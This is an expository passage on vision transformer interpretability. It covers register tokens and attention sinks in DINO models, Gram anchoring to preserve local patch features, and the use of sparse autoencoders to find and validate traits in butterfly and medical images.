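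A vision transformer may not need the information its registers hold. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two ways of disabling registers in small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. One sets the registers to zero, and the other replaces them with average values, which contain nothing specific to the picture. Setting them to zero changed the last layer's attention 29 times as much as using averages did in DINOv2, and 177 times as much in DINOv3. Probes could identify a picture's class from individual registers, but none of the tasks tested required that information.

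*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) offers an explanation. The attention weights in each head must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. Most registers that receive a lot of attention contribute almost nothing to the other tokens, so the head can attend to them with little effect. A smaller group sends much the same update to all the other tokens. Registers therefore move this computation out of the image patches but don't eliminate it.

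This function would be hard to discover by labeling neurons according to what activates them. If a neuron is active on plain background, an automatic method might label it "sky", even though its role is to create a token that attracts attention.

Registers also don't make the rest of the representation follow the objects in a picture. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside a box drawn around the main object. The rate was 42.7% for a label-trained transformer and 41.5% after they added registers. It was only 45.3% for DINO's transformer, although that model has no high-norm tokens, and 71.1% for a convolutional network trained with DINO's method.

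They suggest that attention spreads information about the object into the background, which usually covers more patches. Limiting each patch's attention to nearby patches in a small transformer trained with labels raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, which are active around an animal but not on it, could also result from this spreading.

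### Local features that decline during long training

DINOv3 used registers from the start, but its patch features still became less local as training went on. Siméoni and colleagues discovered this by testing the network on labelled data throughout training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored lower at the end of training than early on at outlining objects in Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs.

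The patch tokens became more similar to the class token, and maps of the patches most similar to a chosen one included more and more unrelated patches. The patches' norms stayed stable, so high-norm tokens were not the cause.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds the loss

L(Gram) = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where X_S contains the student's patch features and X_G those of an earlier teacher, all rescaled to length 1. Each product is a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches. Suppose two patches had the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) early in training, with a similarity of 0. If both rotate by 45 degrees, the similarity and the loss stay at 0. If the second drifts to (0.8, 0.6), the similarity becomes 0.8 and the loss is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, since the table contains each pair twice.

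The researchers added this loss only after a million steps, and the patch features improved noticeably within 10,000 more steps. Teachers from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well, but one from step 1,000,000 made the results worse, presumably because its own patch features had already declined.

*HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, uses the same remedy. However, *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that preserving similarities within one view of a picture doesn't guarantee that a patch keeps its colour information or matches the same spot in another view. In its experiments, the effects on these two properties depended on the model's size and the choice of teacher.

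### Looking for traits without labels for them

If networks learn features that nobody specified, some might be new to science. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested a method for finding such features. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on DINOv3's patch activations and first checked whether the features matched known concepts.

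They counted a concept as covered if at least one feature matched it with an average precision of 0.3 or more. Average precision is high when patches showing the concept activate the feature more than other patches do. On the everyday scenes of ADE20K, principal components analysis covered 8% of the concepts, a basic autoencoder 26%, and the best version 58%. The best version also covered seven of ten annotated fish body parts. Rare parts were harder to find, which is a drawback for a method meant to discover unfamiliar things.

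Beattie and colleagues then turned to *Heliconius* butterflies. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved wing patterns so alike that some of their subspecies look almost identical. The researchers ranked features by how well they separated the two species in three pairs of lookalike subspecies:

selectivity = 2 × |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures of each species. U is the number of pairs, one picture from each species, in which the picture of the first species activates the feature more. If that happens in 90% of pairs, the selectivity is 0.8. A useless feature scores 0, and one that separates the species perfectly scores 1.

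A butterfly expert on the team examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair. Between three and five of them matched traits that biologists already use to tell the species apart, and the top feature did so in all three pairs. These top features responded to the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays and the position of a red patch on the forewing. The ranking let the expert check only a few features instead of thousands.

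This doesn't show that the method can discover new traits, which Beattie and colleagues leave to future work. The ranking also requires species labels, even though the autoencoder doesn't. The method did reveal a labelling error the researchers hadn't known about. The picture labelled *melpomene* that most strongly activated one of the features was actually an *erato*.

Research on medical images has so far provided similar evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten features recovered 87.8% of the full representation's performance on later tasks. A separate language model classified the features as corresponding to single concepts. This makes the features easier to describe, but that classification can't establish that a feature is a new sign of disease.

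### Confirming a finding without a label

A test that scores features by how well they match known traits gives no credit for finding a new one. In the butterfly study, up to two of the five top features for each pair of species didn't match a known diagnostic trait. An unmatched feature could reflect a trait that biologists have missed, a blurred version of a known one, or a difference in how people photographed the two species. High selectivity doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three could produce it.

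Without the breakdown by source, the X-ray classifier's 88.6% accuracy could have been mistaken for evidence that PubMedCLIP had found a visible sign of COVID rather than a shortcut. Researchers therefore need to test a new feature on pictures from other sources, where any accidental clues are likely to be different. They can also edit the suspected trait in a picture while keeping everything else the same, and check whether the feature's activation changes.

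These tests can show what a feature responds to, but not whether it matters in biology. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) illustrates this with two models trained on gene activity in single cells instead of images. Their features reflected much of what biologists know about how genes group together, but very little about which genes control others.

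Biologists would have to confirm a butterfly trait by examining the animals themselves. If a feature seemed to respond to the width of a wing band, they could measure the band by hand on new specimens and identify each specimen's species from its DNA. If the widths differed between species, the trait would be real whether or not the network had represented it accurately.
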